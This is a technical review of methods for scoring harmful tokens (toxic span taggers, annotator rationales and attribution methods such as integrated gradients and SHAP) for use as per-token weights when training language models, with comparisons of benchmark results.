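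A newer method makes BERT's attention much more plausible. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, kept the tokens that at least half of the annotators had marked and penalized the squared difference between these marks and the attention of one of BERT's 144 attention heads. Plausibility rose to 0.651. When they varied the weight of the penalty from 0 to 100, plausibility went from 0.122 to 0.678 while classification performance stayed about the same. The bias score stayed between 0.711 and 0.722, so the rationales did not reduce bias in this set-up. Accuracy was 0.696. Its standard deviation between training runs was 0.007, about as large as the accuracy gains that Mathew and colleagues had reported.

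Comprehensiveness was 0.417, slightly lower than for BERT trained on labels alone. When only one of 144 attention heads is supervised, a model can probably learn to reproduce human marks in that head without changing much about how it classifies. The head then works more like a small tagging model attached to the classifier than an explanation of it.

Plausibility is a more useful measure than faithfulness for training weights, because a trainer who masks harmful tokens needs high scores on harmful text and low scores elsewhere, whether or not the scores explain a classifier's verdict. Faithful scores can even lead the trainer to mask harmless words. If a classifier relies on the word "muslims", a faithful explanation gives that word a high score and the trainer masks it. But plausibility is only as useful as the human marks it is measured against. On HateXplain, a scorer gains credit for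 marking "islamic" in the immigration post and loses credit for marking "idiot", so a trainer who wants to mask harmful words should test scorers against marks of harmful words instead.

Faithfulness matters more when nobody has marked spans in the kind of text the trainer wants to score, because the trainer then has to rely on the tokens that drive the classifier's prediction and has to know which ones they are. Comprehensiveness also checks what masking leaves behind. If the classifier still gives a post a 0.8 probability of being hateful without the marked tokens, then by the classifier's standard the language model will be training on hateful text at full weight.

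### Choosing a target when annotators differ

Muscato and colleagues trained Eilertsen and colleagues' model on several targets, including the tokens that a majority of annotators marked, the tokens that any annotator marked, randomly sampled tokens, and soft targets that keep the degree of agreement. They used HateXplain and HateBRXplain. HateBRXplain contains 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians, and two experts marked its rationales with an agreement (alpha) of 0.62.

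| Target for the attention | Plausibility on HateXplain | Plausibility on HateBRXplain |
|---|---|---|
| Majority's tokens | 0.651 | 0.745 |
| Tokens that any annotator marked | 0.612 | 0.556 |
| Randomly sampled tokens | 0.635 | 0.535 |
| Best soft target | 0.681 | 0.655 |

Muscato and colleagues conclude from all their measures that softer targets generally work better, but here the soft target is better only on HateXplain, where annotators agree less. A more worrying result is that the random target did almost as well as the majority's tokens on HateXplain, which suggests that the model learned little from exactly which words the crowd workers chose. The random target did far worse on the experts' rationales.

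Tchuente Mondjo (2026) points out in *Bi-Attention HateXplain* that the recurrent network's attention can vary widely between neighbouring words that should have similar weights. Soft targets don't solve this problem. In a training corpus, a threshold on these attention scores would mask some words of a hateful phrase and leave others.

### Rationales in other languages

Newer collections cover more languages. *X-MuTeST* (2026) provides word-level rationales in Hindi, Telugu and English. *ParsHate* (2026) covers ten years of Persian hate speech and combines the marked spans with labels for three rhetorical strategies of implicit hate. Those labels could help with comments that are hostile but contain no insult, because they at least record the kind of hostility the marked words express.

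STATE ToxiCN, a collection of 8,029 Chinese posts, may have the most useful design for training weights. According to *AEGIS* (2026), its annotations separate the target of a statement from the argument, which is what the post says about the target. A trainer could therefore give the argument a high harm score and leave the group's name at full weight. HateXplain's single highlight doesn't distinguish the words that name the group from those that attack it.

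## Models trained to tag toxic spans

Annotators can mark a few thousand posts by hand, but not a whole training corpus. Researchers therefore use the marked posts to train taggers, models that find harmful words in new text. Most of the SemEval teams that described their systems built one, and the competition tested them all on the same 2,000 posts with the same measure.

### How a tagger labels words

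A tagger tags every word in a post, a task called sequence labelling. The usual tags are B for the first word of a toxic span, I for a later word inside it and O for a word outside any span. The words of "bunch of cowards" would get B, I and I.

Most teams started from a pretrained encoder such as BERT, which had learned to predict hidden words in ordinary text. An encoder reads a post in both directions, so its representation of a word depends on the words before and after it. This matters for a phrase like "piece of crap", where "piece" sounds harmless until "crap" appears. The teams added a small output layer that turns each word's representation into a score for each tag, and trained it together with the encoder on the marked posts.

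If the tagger chooses each word's tag separately, the tags may contradict each other. Suppose the output layer produces these scores:

| Word | B | I | O |
|---|---|---|---|
| piece | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| of | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| crap | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The highest score in each row gives B, O, I, which makes no sense because an I can't follow an O. A conditional random field (CRF) avoids this by scoring whole sequences of tags. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *HITSZ-HLT at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, write the score of a tag sequence y as

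S(y) = Σₖ h(yₖ) + Σₖ A(yₖ, yₖ₊₁)

Here h(yₖ) is the k-th word's score for its tag, and A is a learned score for each pair of neighbouring tags. Suppose A is −3 for an O followed by an I and 0 for every other pair. Then B, O, I scores 2 + 1.5 + 2 − 3 = 2.5. B, I, I scores 5, the highest of the 27 possible sequences, so the tagger marks the whole phrase, including "of".

A CRF often adds little. *WLV-RIT at SemEval-2021 Task 5* reports a score of 65.38 on the competition's test posts for BERT with a plain output layer and 65.17 with a CRF.

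### The probability behind the tag

The tags are yes-or-no decisions, but a trainer who wants soft weights can use the probabilities behind them. Without a CRF, a word's score is the probability of B plus the probability of I, which for "of" in the example is 0.45. With a CRF, each tag sequence has the probability

P(y) = exp(S(y)) / Σ exp(S(y′))

where the sum runs over all possible sequences. Adding up the probabilities of every sequence that marks "of" gives 0.65. The neighbouring words have raised the score, and a trainer who set the weight to one minus the score would give "of" a weight of 0.35.

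A tagger learns from gold spans, so its score for a word estimates how likely the gold span is to include that word, not how bad the word is. A mild insult that raters nearly always mark can get a higher score than a vicious phrase they disagree about.

Competitors had to turn the probabilities back into hard marks, usually with a threshold of 0.5. Satława and colleagues instead computed a separate threshold for each comment, chosen to give the highest expected F1 if the tagger's probabilities were right. This raised their average score from 66.43 to 67.00 when they trained on extra machine-made examples and lowered it from 66.88 to 66.64 when they didn't. Scores varied by about one point between training runs, so neither change means much.

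### Predicting where a span starts and ends

A boundary model predicts where a span starts and ends instead of tagging every word. In Zhu and colleagues' version, one classifier estimates the probability that a token starts a span, and another estimates the probability that it ends one. The program keeps every start and end with a probability above 0.5 and pairs each start with the nearest end to its right.

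This can fail badly in posts with several spans. One test post begins "People make stupid decisions" and ends "There is no cure for stupidity." Its gold spans are "stupid" and "stupidity", a total of 15 characters. If the model missed the end of "stupid", the program would join the start of that word to the end of "stupidity" and mark 91 characters, most of them harmless. Zhu and colleagues found that the boundary model did slightly better than tagging on posts with at most one span (69.11 against 68.49) and clearly worse on posts with more than one (73.74 against 77.10).

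Taggers are also more convenient as a source of per-token training weights. A boundary model gives no probabilities for the words in the middle of a span, so a trainer would have to construct those probabilities.

### The winner and the runner-up

Zhu and colleagues won the competition by combining three models: BERT with a CRF, BERT with a recurrent layer before the CRF, and the boundary model. Individually, the models scored 69.44, 69.34 and 69.34. The team kept each character that at least two models had marked, which raised the score to 70.83.

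The runner-up, described in *S-NLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021), finished 0.06 points behind. It started from a version of RoBERTa, an improved BERT, that other developers had already trained to classify whole comments as toxic. Starting from this version scored 0.68 points higher than starting from ordinary RoBERTa. The classifier had been trained on Civil Comments, the archive that also supplied the competition's posts, so the gain might be smaller on text from elsewhere.

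The team then used its best tagger to label 30,000 more toxic posts from the archive, and trained a second tagger on these and the original posts. The second tagger learned from the first one's probabilities rather than from hard tags. The loss excluded words for which the first tagger's confidence was below a threshold. This is a form of loss masking, but it removes unreliable labels rather than harmful text.

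The extra posts, almost four times as many as in the original training set, raised the score only from 69.44 to 69.54. The team suspects that the second tagger mostly learned to repeat the first one's mistakes.

Their other model kept RoBERTa fixed, combined its representations with two other kinds of word representation, and scored 70.26. Marking only the characters that both models marked scored 70.77, while marking those that either marked scored 69.12. Requiring agreement removed many false alarms, so it is a sensible choice for a trainer who plans to use unlikelihood loss.

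All the scores in this table are like for like, because they use the official measure and the same test posts.

| System | F1 |
|---|---|
| Winner: vote of three models | 70.83 |
| Runner-up: characters that both models marked | 70.77 |
| RoBERTa trained on whole-comment labels, with a CRF | 69.89 |
| BERT with a CRF, from the winning team | 69.44 |
| Median of the 91 teams | 67.58 |
| BERT with a plain output layer, from WLV-RIT | 65.38 |
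| List of 119 words from the training spans | 64.98 |
| Unfiltered word list, from WLV-RIT | 40.86 |

### Why a word list comes so close

Zhu and colleagues also built the list of 119 words. They kept each word that fell inside a gold span in more than half of its occurrences in the training posts, then marked it as toxic wherever it appeared in the test posts. The list scored 2.6 points below the median team and 5.85 below the winner.

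It had a higher precision than the winning system, 76.71 against 75.01, and a lower recall, 82.22 against 89.66. (Both F1 scores are lower than the corresponding precision and recall because the team averaged each measure over posts separately.)

A word list can do this well mainly because most gold spans are single words and the same few insults recur. It also helps that every post is toxic, since "stupid" is usually an insult in such a post and ignoring context rarely causes errors.

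Filtering the word list matters a lot. The WLV-RIT team combined online profanity lists with the toxic words from the training spans, without a filter, and scored 40.86. Like the HateXplain list, theirs could include harmless words from longer phrases. Zhu and colleagues tested a general lexicon of 2,989 abusive words, which scored 50.98. When they added synonyms and similar words to their own list, recall rose by one or two points, but precision fell by more and F1 dropped to about 64.

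The share of a word's occurrences that fall inside gold spans could serve as a per-token score that takes little compute. But it gives a word the same score in every context, and it is calculated only from toxic posts. In a general corpus, many uses of "stupid" describe a mistake, a question or the writer, and the score would penalize all of them.

### What the taggers get wrong

The competitors lost more points on posts without a gold span than on anything else. Nguyen and colleagues' final system marked text as toxic in 308 of the 394 such posts in the test set, which lowered its score by 15.4 points, more than half of the points it lost. Its overall score implies an average of about 83 on the posts that do have a gold span.

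The team believes many of the 308 posts were annotated incorrectly. One of them calls somebody a "moron" and wishes a soldier had shot him. A trainer would want to mask the insults in such a post, so in cases like this the competition penalized the right behaviour.

Multi-word spans were the other big weakness. Nguyen and colleagues' system missed at least one word in 158 of the test set's 200 multi-word spans (79%). It found 38 of the 136 two-word spans completely, and four of the 64 longer ones. It missed only 218 single-word spans, about 13% of the total.

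Some of these misses are harmless, such as finding only "cowards" in "Bunch of cowards". But the system also marked only "burn them" in "burn them at the stake", and nothing at all in "big, fat, orange buffoon". Pavlopoulos and colleagues note that short spans are mostly swear words and obvious insults, whereas longer ones depend on context and are rarer in the training data. A language model trained with such scores would therefore learn less from common insults but would still learn many threats and unusual insults at full weight.

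Schouten and colleagues found in their error analysis that taggers also tend to mark the target of an insult along with the insult. Nguyen and colleagues tried to prevent this by deleting any predicted span that appeared on a list of commonly targeted groups. Together with trimming punctuation, this gained 0.14 points. But the list also removed a racial slur that the tagger had correctly marked, so a trainer who wants to protect group names needs to separate the neutral names from the slurs.

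### Whether there is a ceiling

Disagreement among annotators probably limits how well any tagger can score, but the limit is hard to estimate because the organizers measured agreement with kappa, which doesn't convert into an F1 score.

The empty gold spans suggest a rough limit on a tagger's score. If they are empty mainly because the raters' votes happened to split, a tagger can't predict from the text which posts will have them. A system that marks something in every post can score at most 80.3. The practical limit would then be lower, because raters also disagreed about where an insult began.

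The standard deviation among the teams above the median was only 0.94 points, which is also consistent with a ceiling on scores. But most of those teams trained similar encoders on the same posts, so they may have shared the same weaknesses. The winning team's three models scored almost the same, yet combining them by voting gained another 1.4 points, so each model was making some avoidable errors.

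Small differences near the top of the ranking are therefore weak evidence of which tagger is better for training. It would be more useful to know how each tagger performs on threats, long insults and harmless text.

### Newer taggers on the same data

Later scores come from different test posts or different measures, and few of them can be set beside the 70.83.

Pavlopoulos and colleagues tested taggers on the larger ToxicSpans dataset in 2022. SpanBERT, a variant of BERT trained to fill in whole missing spans, did best with an F1 of 63.0, compared with 59.7 for ordinary BERT. These figures use the competition's measure but aren't comparable with its scores, because far more of the ToxicSpans posts have no gold span.

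*You Only Prompt Once* used the same dataset in 2023. It reports scores of 64.0 for SpanBERT and 64.3 for T5, a Google language model, after prompt tuning, which trains only a short sequence of vectors added to the input and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The two scores are directly comparable and practically equal. Prompt tuning took 838 seconds, and training SpanBERT took 3,334 seconds.

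The same study changed the spelling of toxic words in 100 posts by repeating letters or inserting spaces. The prompt-tuned model found the same span as before in 57 posts, missed some or all of it in 38 and did better in five. People use such spellings to get past moderators, so a web corpus will contain them.

Dmonte, Oruche and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Performance of Large Language Models on Subjective Span Identification Tasks*, used the competition's training and test posts. BERT-large scored 79.4, compared with 77.7 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama and 77.5 for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen, both trained on the same spans. These scores are F1 on tokens, so the three models can be compared with one another, but the 79.4 doesn't show that BERT-large would have beaten the competition's winner. BERT-large scored 65.2 when only exact matches counted. It also beat a 7-billion-parameter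 Qwen at every training size the team tried, from 200 to 1,000 posts.

*Something Just Like TRuST* reports a similar result on its own re-annotated data, which include about 11,000 posts with careful human labels. SpanBERT outperformed the large language models, although GPT-4o came close. The language models in both studies date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better, but a small tagger is much cheaper for scoring billions of tokens.

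### Other languages and other kinds of text

Training a span tagger requires marked spans, so someone has to create them where none exist. *MUTEX* (2026) trains a multilingual encoder with a CRF on manual labels to tag toxic spans in Urdu posts, news and video comments. Its token-level F1 of 60 is the first supervised result for Urdu, so there is nothing to compare it with yet.

*ToxiTrace* (2026) trains an encoder to tag toxic spans in Chinese posts without manually marked spans. The training spans start as the words that most influenced a whole-post classifier's prediction, and a large language model corrects their boundaries. The quality of those two models' outputs limits the encoder's accuracy.

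*From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes a monitor that stops a model's harmful answer partway through. To get token labels for it, the team first labelled tokens that an uncensored model and a safety-trained model rated very differently, and then tokens that GPT-4o-mini deleted to make an answer harmless. They found neither set of labels acceptable and instead used a simpler rule based on parts of speech, which did better.

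Some taggers look for spans other than toxic words, such as the targets of implicit hate. *Implicit Hate Target Span Detection in Zero- and Few-Shot Settings*, by Boudraa, Favre and Urena, reports F1 scores of 75.8 and 72.5 for RoBERTa-large on two collections of hateful posts. Those scores can't be compared with results on toxic words, but RoBERTa-large beat a Llama model about three times its size.

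### Code review

*ToxiSpanSE* (Sarker, Sultana and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed study of a specialised domain. It presents a tagger for the comments that programmers write on each other's code. General toxicity detectors do badly on these comments because words such as "kill" and "die" have technical meanings in programming. Two annotators followed a written rubric to mark the toxic spans in 3,757 comments. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.81, and they settled their differences by discussion. The dataset also contains 15,894 comments that earlier annotators had labelled non-toxic, which the researchers assumed had no toxic spans.

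The best model, based on RoBERTa, scored an F1 of 0.88, against 0.69 for a list of 167 common toxic words. The 0.88 isn't comparable to the SemEval winner's 0.7083, because Sarker and colleagues averaged it only over sentences that contain a gold span, so false alarms in clean sentences don't lower it. On SemEval posts with a gold span, Nguyen and colleagues' system averaged about 0.83. The remaining gap could come from the more consistent labels, the use of tokens instead of characters, or the shorter texts.

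False alarms were the most common error. The tagger marked something in 2,226 clean sentences, marked nothing in 235 toxic ones and got the span partly wrong in another 945. About 30% of the sentences it flagged had no gold span. In one of them, the reviewer used "stupid" to describe themselves, and in another, "WTF" was the name of a software library. The word list had a higher F1 than this tagger on clean sentences (0.95 against 0.92).

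*Combating Toxic Language* (2025), a review of this research, reports the score of the BERT version of the tagger (0.86) alongside that of ToxiCR (0.889), which classifies whole comments and was trained on the same data. These scores also measure different tasks, since ToxiCR only has to decide whether a comment is toxic, not which words make it toxic.

The choice of threshold explains some of the false alarms. Sarker and colleagues tried every value from 0.01 to 0.99 and chose 0.12 because it gave the best F1 on toxic sentences, without considering clean ones. The tagger therefore counts a token with a probability of 0.2 as toxic, but a trainer who weighted tokens by one minus the probability would still give that token a weight of 0.8. Anyone who uses a tagger's probabilities as training scores has to check them first against harmful and harmless text in realistic proportions.

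## Reading token scores off a document classifier

A tagger learns from posts in which people have marked the harmful words, and such posts are scarce. Labels for whole documents are far more common, and Civil Comments alone has them for about two million comments. To use an attribution method, a developer trains a classifier on these document labels, runs it on a new text, and divides its output among the tokens.

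Token attribution methods are meant to explain a classifier's predictions, so a high score should mean that a token influenced the classifier, not necessarily that the token is harmful.

### Attention weights

The cheapest scores are numbers that many classifiers compute anyway. A typical recurrent classifier first turns each token into a vector hₜ, which also carries information about the neighbouring tokens. An attention layer gives each vector a weight aₜ and computes the weighted average

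h = Σₜ aₜ hₜ

The classifier predicts the label from h, and the attribution method simply takes aₜ as the token's score.

Attention weights are never negative, so they can't show that a word made a text less toxic. They also apply to each word's vector rather than the word itself, and that vector already contains some information about neighbouring words. A high weight on "you" may therefore reflect the "idiot" beside it. BERT also has 144 attention heads in 12 layers, so one has to choose which to use. Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2022) averaged the heads of the last layer.

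### Erasing one word at a time

Input erasure deletes a token, runs the classifier again and takes the fall in its output as the token's score:

score(t) = f(x) − f(x without t)

In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) scored words in film reviews by erasing them and measuring the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label, averaged over all the sentences containing the word. The most important word for two of their three models was "masterpiece". Some words had negative scores, meaning the model did better without them. One was "bonehead" in a favourable review that praised "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer".

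Erasure can fail when a text contains more than one toxic word. Suppose a classifier rates the comment "You are a stupid idiot" at 0.95. Deleting only "stupid" or only "idiot" lowers the score to 0.94, while deleting both lowers it to 0.05. Deleting "You" lowers the score by 0.03 as long as at least one insult remains, so erasure gives "You" a higher score than either insult. Deleting "are" or "a" makes no difference. The last column of the table gives the Shapley values, which the section on LIME and SHAP explains.

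| Word | Classifier's output without it | Erasure score | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| You | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| are | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| stupid | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| idiot | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.44 |

Each insult hides the effect of the other, because either one alone is enough for a high classifier score. The five erasure scores add up to 0.05, although the two insults together account for 0.90 of the output. "You" has the highest score, so masking only the top-scoring word would leave both insults in training at full weight.

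Deleting words in pairs would solve the problem in this example, but a 200-token comment has 19,900 pairs, and a third insult would mask the effect again. Li and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to look for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the classifier's decision. In the example, that set is "stupid" and "idiot". The method does not give each word a graded score.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

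A neural classifier receives each token as a list of numbers, its embedding. The gradient measures how fast the output changes as each of these numbers changes. Gradient saliency uses the size of a token's gradient as its score, and a common variant multiplies the gradient by the embedding. One backward pass gives the gradients for every token, so the method takes little more compute than running the classifier.

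Gradients miss an input's contribution when the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only reason that the output is 1. A classifier's score can level off in the same way, so if a document contains one insult, a small change to another may barely affect the score.

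Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′, an input meant to contain no information, to the real input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. Its average is 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

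For text, the researchers recommend a baseline in which every embedding is zero. No real word has a zero embedding, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero represents a lack of importance. The index i refers to a single number in an embedding, so a token's score is the sum of the scores for all the numbers in its embedding.

The method has a property called completeness:

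Σᵢ IGᵢ = F(x) − F(x′)

If the baseline scores 0.05 in the example, the scores of the five words must add up to 0.90, whereas the erasure scores added up to only 0.05. Completeness doesn't guarantee that the insults, rather than "You", get most of this total. It does provide a check on the calculation, which approximates the integral by a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the right value. Each step needs a gradient, so the method takes 20 to 300 times as much computation as plain saliency. The number of steps doesn't grow directly with the length of the text, whereas erasure needs a separate run for every token.

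### LIME and SHAP

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one text. For text, the program makes many copies with different words deleted and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a linear model,

g(z) = φ₀ + Σᵢ φᵢ zᵢ

where zᵢ is 1 if word i is present in a copy and 0 if it isn't. Copies that resemble the original count more in the fit, and a penalty keeps the model simple. The coefficient φᵢ is the word's score. Because some copies lack both "stupid" and "idiot", LIME can detect that the two words matter together, although a linear model can only approximate a rule such as "either insult is enough".

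LIME chooses its altered copies of a document at random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty in the scores. Running LIME twice on the same corpus could therefore produce somewhat different training weights.

SHAP uses the same linear form but takes its scores from cooperative game theory, where Shapley values divide a joint payoff among the players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the words as the players and the classifier's output as the payoff. Imagine adding the words one at a time, in every possible order, and recording how much each word changes the output when it arrives. A word's Shapley value is its average change:

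φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

M is the number of words and S runs over all the sets of words that leave out word i.

In half of the orders, "stupid" is added before "idiot" and raises the output by 0.87 on average. In the other half, it is added after "idiot" and raises the output by only 0.01. Its Shapley value is the average of these two increases, 0.44, and "idiot" has the same value. "You" adds 0.03 if an insult is already present, which happens in two thirds of the orders, so its value is 0.02. The three values sum to 0.90, as do the integrated gradients attributions with a baseline score of 0.05.

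Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only scores of this linear form with three properties. The scores add up to the output, absent words get zero, and a word's score never falls when the model changes so that the word contributes more. LIME's usual settings don't guarantee all three. The researchers found settings that do, and with them LIME's regression returns Shapley values. A copy that keeps k of the M words then has the weight

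π = (M − 1) / [ (M choose k) × k × (M − k) ]

For a five-word text, this gives 0.2 to copies with one or four words and 0.067 to copies with two or three. An exact calculation needs every possible copy. There are 32 for five words and about 10⁶⁰ for 200, so programs use a sample.

Erasure, LIME and SHAP all run the classifier on altered text. For example, deleting "stupid" from "You are a stupid idiot" leaves "You are a idiot". Sundararajan and colleagues warn that the output may change simply because the classifier never saw such text in training.

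### From attributions to training scores

Attribution scores differ in size from text to text, so Schouten and colleagues followed one of the SemEval teams and divided each text's scores by their sum. They then marked every token above a threshold. The rescaled scores are relative to the other tokens in the same text, which causes problems when a trainer applies one threshold to a whole corpus.

Because the rescaled scores must add up to 1, a short text can have a high-scoring word even if it is harmless. In the five-word text "Water the tomatoes every morning", at least one word scores 0.2 or more, however harmless the classifier finds the text. The same threshold can miss real insults in a longer text. In a 200-token comment, the average score is 0.005. If the comment contains ten insults with equal scores, none of them can score above 0.1 unless other words have negative scores, so a threshold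 of 0.2 would miss them all.

Negative scores make rescaling unstable. If two words score 0.30 and −0.28 and the rest score zero, the sum is 0.02, and dividing by it turns the scores into 15 and −14.

Schouten and colleagues found that integrated gradients, with a threshold chosen for accuracy on toxic posts, marked something in 93% of HateXplain's harmless posts and in about 80% of the harmless comments they had added to the SemEval data. When they marked nothing in posts that the classifier itself called non-toxic, these shares fell to about 19% and 5%. A stricter threshold also cut the share of marked harmless comments in the SemEval data from 80% to 29%, but it lowered F1 on toxic comments from 57.6 to 53.2.

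A trainer could skip the rescaling and use the raw scores from integrated gradients or SHAP, which add up to a small number for a harmless text. But these methods divide the classifier's output among the words, so a word's score tends to fall as the text around it becomes more harmful. In the example, each insult has a Shapley value of 0.44, so a weight of one minus the score would be 0.56. If either word were the only insult, its value would be close to 0.9 and its weight about 0.1. A tagger doesn't have this problem, because it estimates a separate probability for each word. Dividing the logit, the classifier's output before it is converted to a probability, may reduce the problem because the logit has no upper limit.

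### Accuracy on the SemEval data

A few SemEval teams tried attribution. They trained classifiers on external collections of toxic and non-toxic posts, then applied a threshold to the attributions to get spans. Pavlopoulos and colleagues list the six results the teams reported, all measured with the official F1 on the competition's test posts.

| Classifier | Attribution method | F1 |
|---|---|---|
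| LSTM (a recurrent network) | Erasure | 38.29 |
| LSTM | Attention | 49.70 |
| LSTM | Attention | 50.07 |
| Logistic regression | LIME | 58.88 |
| Support vector machine | LIME | 59.21 |
| BERT | SHAP | 59.87 |

The approach's best score is about 11 points below the winning system's and 5 points below the score of the list of 119 words taken from the training spans. The competition's organizers still call the approach promising, because the classifier can be trained without marked spans.

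They also conclude that methods that work with any classifier (erasure, LIME and SHAP) did better than attention, but erasure scored lowest in the table. The same team reported both the erasure result and the attention score of 50.07. The masking described above may have lowered the erasure score, since toxic comments often contain several insults.

The table doesn't show whether SHAP is better than LIME, because the classifiers differ too. LIME with logistic regression came within a point of SHAP with BERT. Logistic regression and the support vector machine are both linear classifiers, which add up a fixed weight for each feature of the text. If the features are words, LIME will mostly recover those weights, and the result is close to a word list learned from comment labels.

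### When a better classifier gives worse spans

A more accurate document classifier can give worse token scores. Pavlopoulos and colleagues found this in 2022 when they compared BERT with a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads text in both directions, on ToxicSpans. They trained both on whole-post labels and used attention weights as token scores, with a threshold tuned on separate posts.

BERT was much better than the BiLSTM at telling toxic posts from harmless ones. Its AUC, the probability that a random toxic post gets a higher score than a random harmless one, was 96.1%, against 90.9% for the BiLSTM. But BERT's spans had an F1 of only 49.1, against 57.7 for the BiLSTM's. A BiLSTM tagger trained on marked spans did only slightly better than the BiLSTM classifier, with an F1 of 58.9.

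The BERT result is even weaker than it looks. Nearly half of ToxicSpans posts have no gold span, so a program that marked nothing would score at most a few points lower.

The researchers don't explain the gap, but the architecture probably matters more than the accuracy. The BiLSTM has one attention layer, and its weights directly determine how much each token's vector contributes to the prediction. BERT's last layer comes after 11 others that have mixed information between tokens, so its attention weights, averaged over heads, may have little to do with the original words. The finding therefore doesn't mean that higher accuracy makes the spans worse. When the researchers gave the same BiLSTM 80,000 more training posts with whole-post labels, its AUC rose to 94.2% and its span F1 to 58.8.

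### Moving to a different kind of text

A pretraining corpus contains many kinds of writing, and a trainer will rarely have marked spans for all of them. Schouten and colleagues tested how well three families of scorer perform when moved between SemEval's news comments and HateXplain's social media posts.

The first family was word lists, which the team either built from the training spans or took from ready-made lists of abusive words. The second was attribution from a BERT classifier trained on whole posts, using saliency, integrated gradients, LIME or DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT passes the difference between the output and a reference output back through the network. The third was BERT taggers. The team tuned each method on one dataset and then tested it on both.

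Each experiment was run in two settings. In the first, the program was given labels showing which posts were toxic. In the second, a BERT classifier labeled the posts, and its mistakes carried over into the spans. The table gives F1 on toxic posts in the first setting. A ready-made list uses no training data, so its score depends only on the test set.

| Method | SemEval, trained on SemEval | HateXplain, trained on HateXplain | SemEval, trained on HateXplain | HateXplain, trained on SemEval |
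|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT tagger | 64.4 | 74.9 | 25.7 | 42.7 |
| List built from training spans | 59.8 | 64.7 | 13.6 | 24.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 57.6 | 54.0 | 35.0 | 34.2 |
| Saliency | 53.6 | 44.1 | 33.2 | 39.0 |
| LIME | 45.9 | 40.6 | 17.6 | 23.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 33.7 | 27.3 | 17.5 | 27.2 |
| Ready-made list, short version | 36.1 | 47.4 | 36.1 | 47.4 |
| Ready-made list, long version | 46.1 | 44.9 | 46.1 | 44.9 |

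Taggers were best on the kind of text they had trained on, but on the other dataset they kept about 50% of their score on average. Attribution methods kept 62%, partly because their scores were low to begin with, and the lists built from training spans kept 34%. Integrated gradients scored about nine points higher than the tagger on SemEval and about nine points lower on HateXplain.

The ready-made lists did best in both directions, but the choice of list matters. On SemEval, the short version was only a point ahead of integrated gradients, and a trainer without marked spans couldn't have known that the long version would do ten points better.

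When the classifier had to decide which posts were toxic, the ready-made lists still scored highest, but their lead on SemEval shrank to about one point on a score that combines toxic and harmless posts. The classifier trained on HateXplain missed many of SemEval's toxic comments, which cut the long list's F1 on toxic comments from 46.1 to 23.4. When the classifier was trained on SemEval and tested on HateXplain, the lists kept 86% of their combined score.

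The team then examined 450 errors, 75 for each family on each dataset, and weighted them to represent all the errors. Attribution's errors were mostly missed toxic words. It failed to mark plainly toxic words in about 37% of its errors on both datasets, and integrated gradients marked nothing in 1,209 of the 1,710 SemEval posts it got wrong. This may be partly because the threshold came from HateXplain's short posts, while SemEval's comments are longer, so the rescaled scores spread over more words.

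Attribution also had the lowest share of errors involving false alarms, at 22% on HateXplain and 26% on SemEval, compared with 48% and 61% for the taggers. The ready-made list made many of its errors by matching parts of words, such as "ho" in "somehow" and "lame" in "blame", which matching only whole words could avoid.

If a trainer masks the loss with these scores, the attribution errors leave many insults at full weight. False alarms do more harm with unlikelihood loss, so reducing them may matter more there than raising F1. The study covers only BERT on two datasets and didn't test attention weights, so newer classifiers may transfer better.

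### Why the methods disagree

Two attribution methods applied to the same classifier and text can pick out different words. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how often this happens. For text, they applied LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient methods to an LSTM that sorts news articles by topic, then compared the 11 words each method ranked highest, about a quarter of the average text.

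Feature agreement is the share of top words that two methods have in common. It was 0.61 for plain gradients and gradients multiplied by the input, two closely related methods, compared with about 0.25 for two random lists. Rank agreement also requires a word to hold the same position in both lists, and it was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Rank agreement matters less for training weights, because a threshold depends only on which words are above it. But even a feature agreement of 0.61 means that switching between two similar methods would change about four in ten of the top words.

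Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had run into such disagreements. In 86% of the responses to a separate survey, people either resolved them with an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or didn't know how to resolve them.

Some disagreement between attribution methods comes from different definitions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace it to choices that users rarely see, such as the baseline, the path from the baseline to the input, and what it means for a word to be absent. For example, if a function returns the smaller of two numbers, with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give all the credit to the 1, which limits the output, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues describe this case and admit that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. Sarpong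 and Commey also cite a proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements together, so better engineering won't remove the disagreement.

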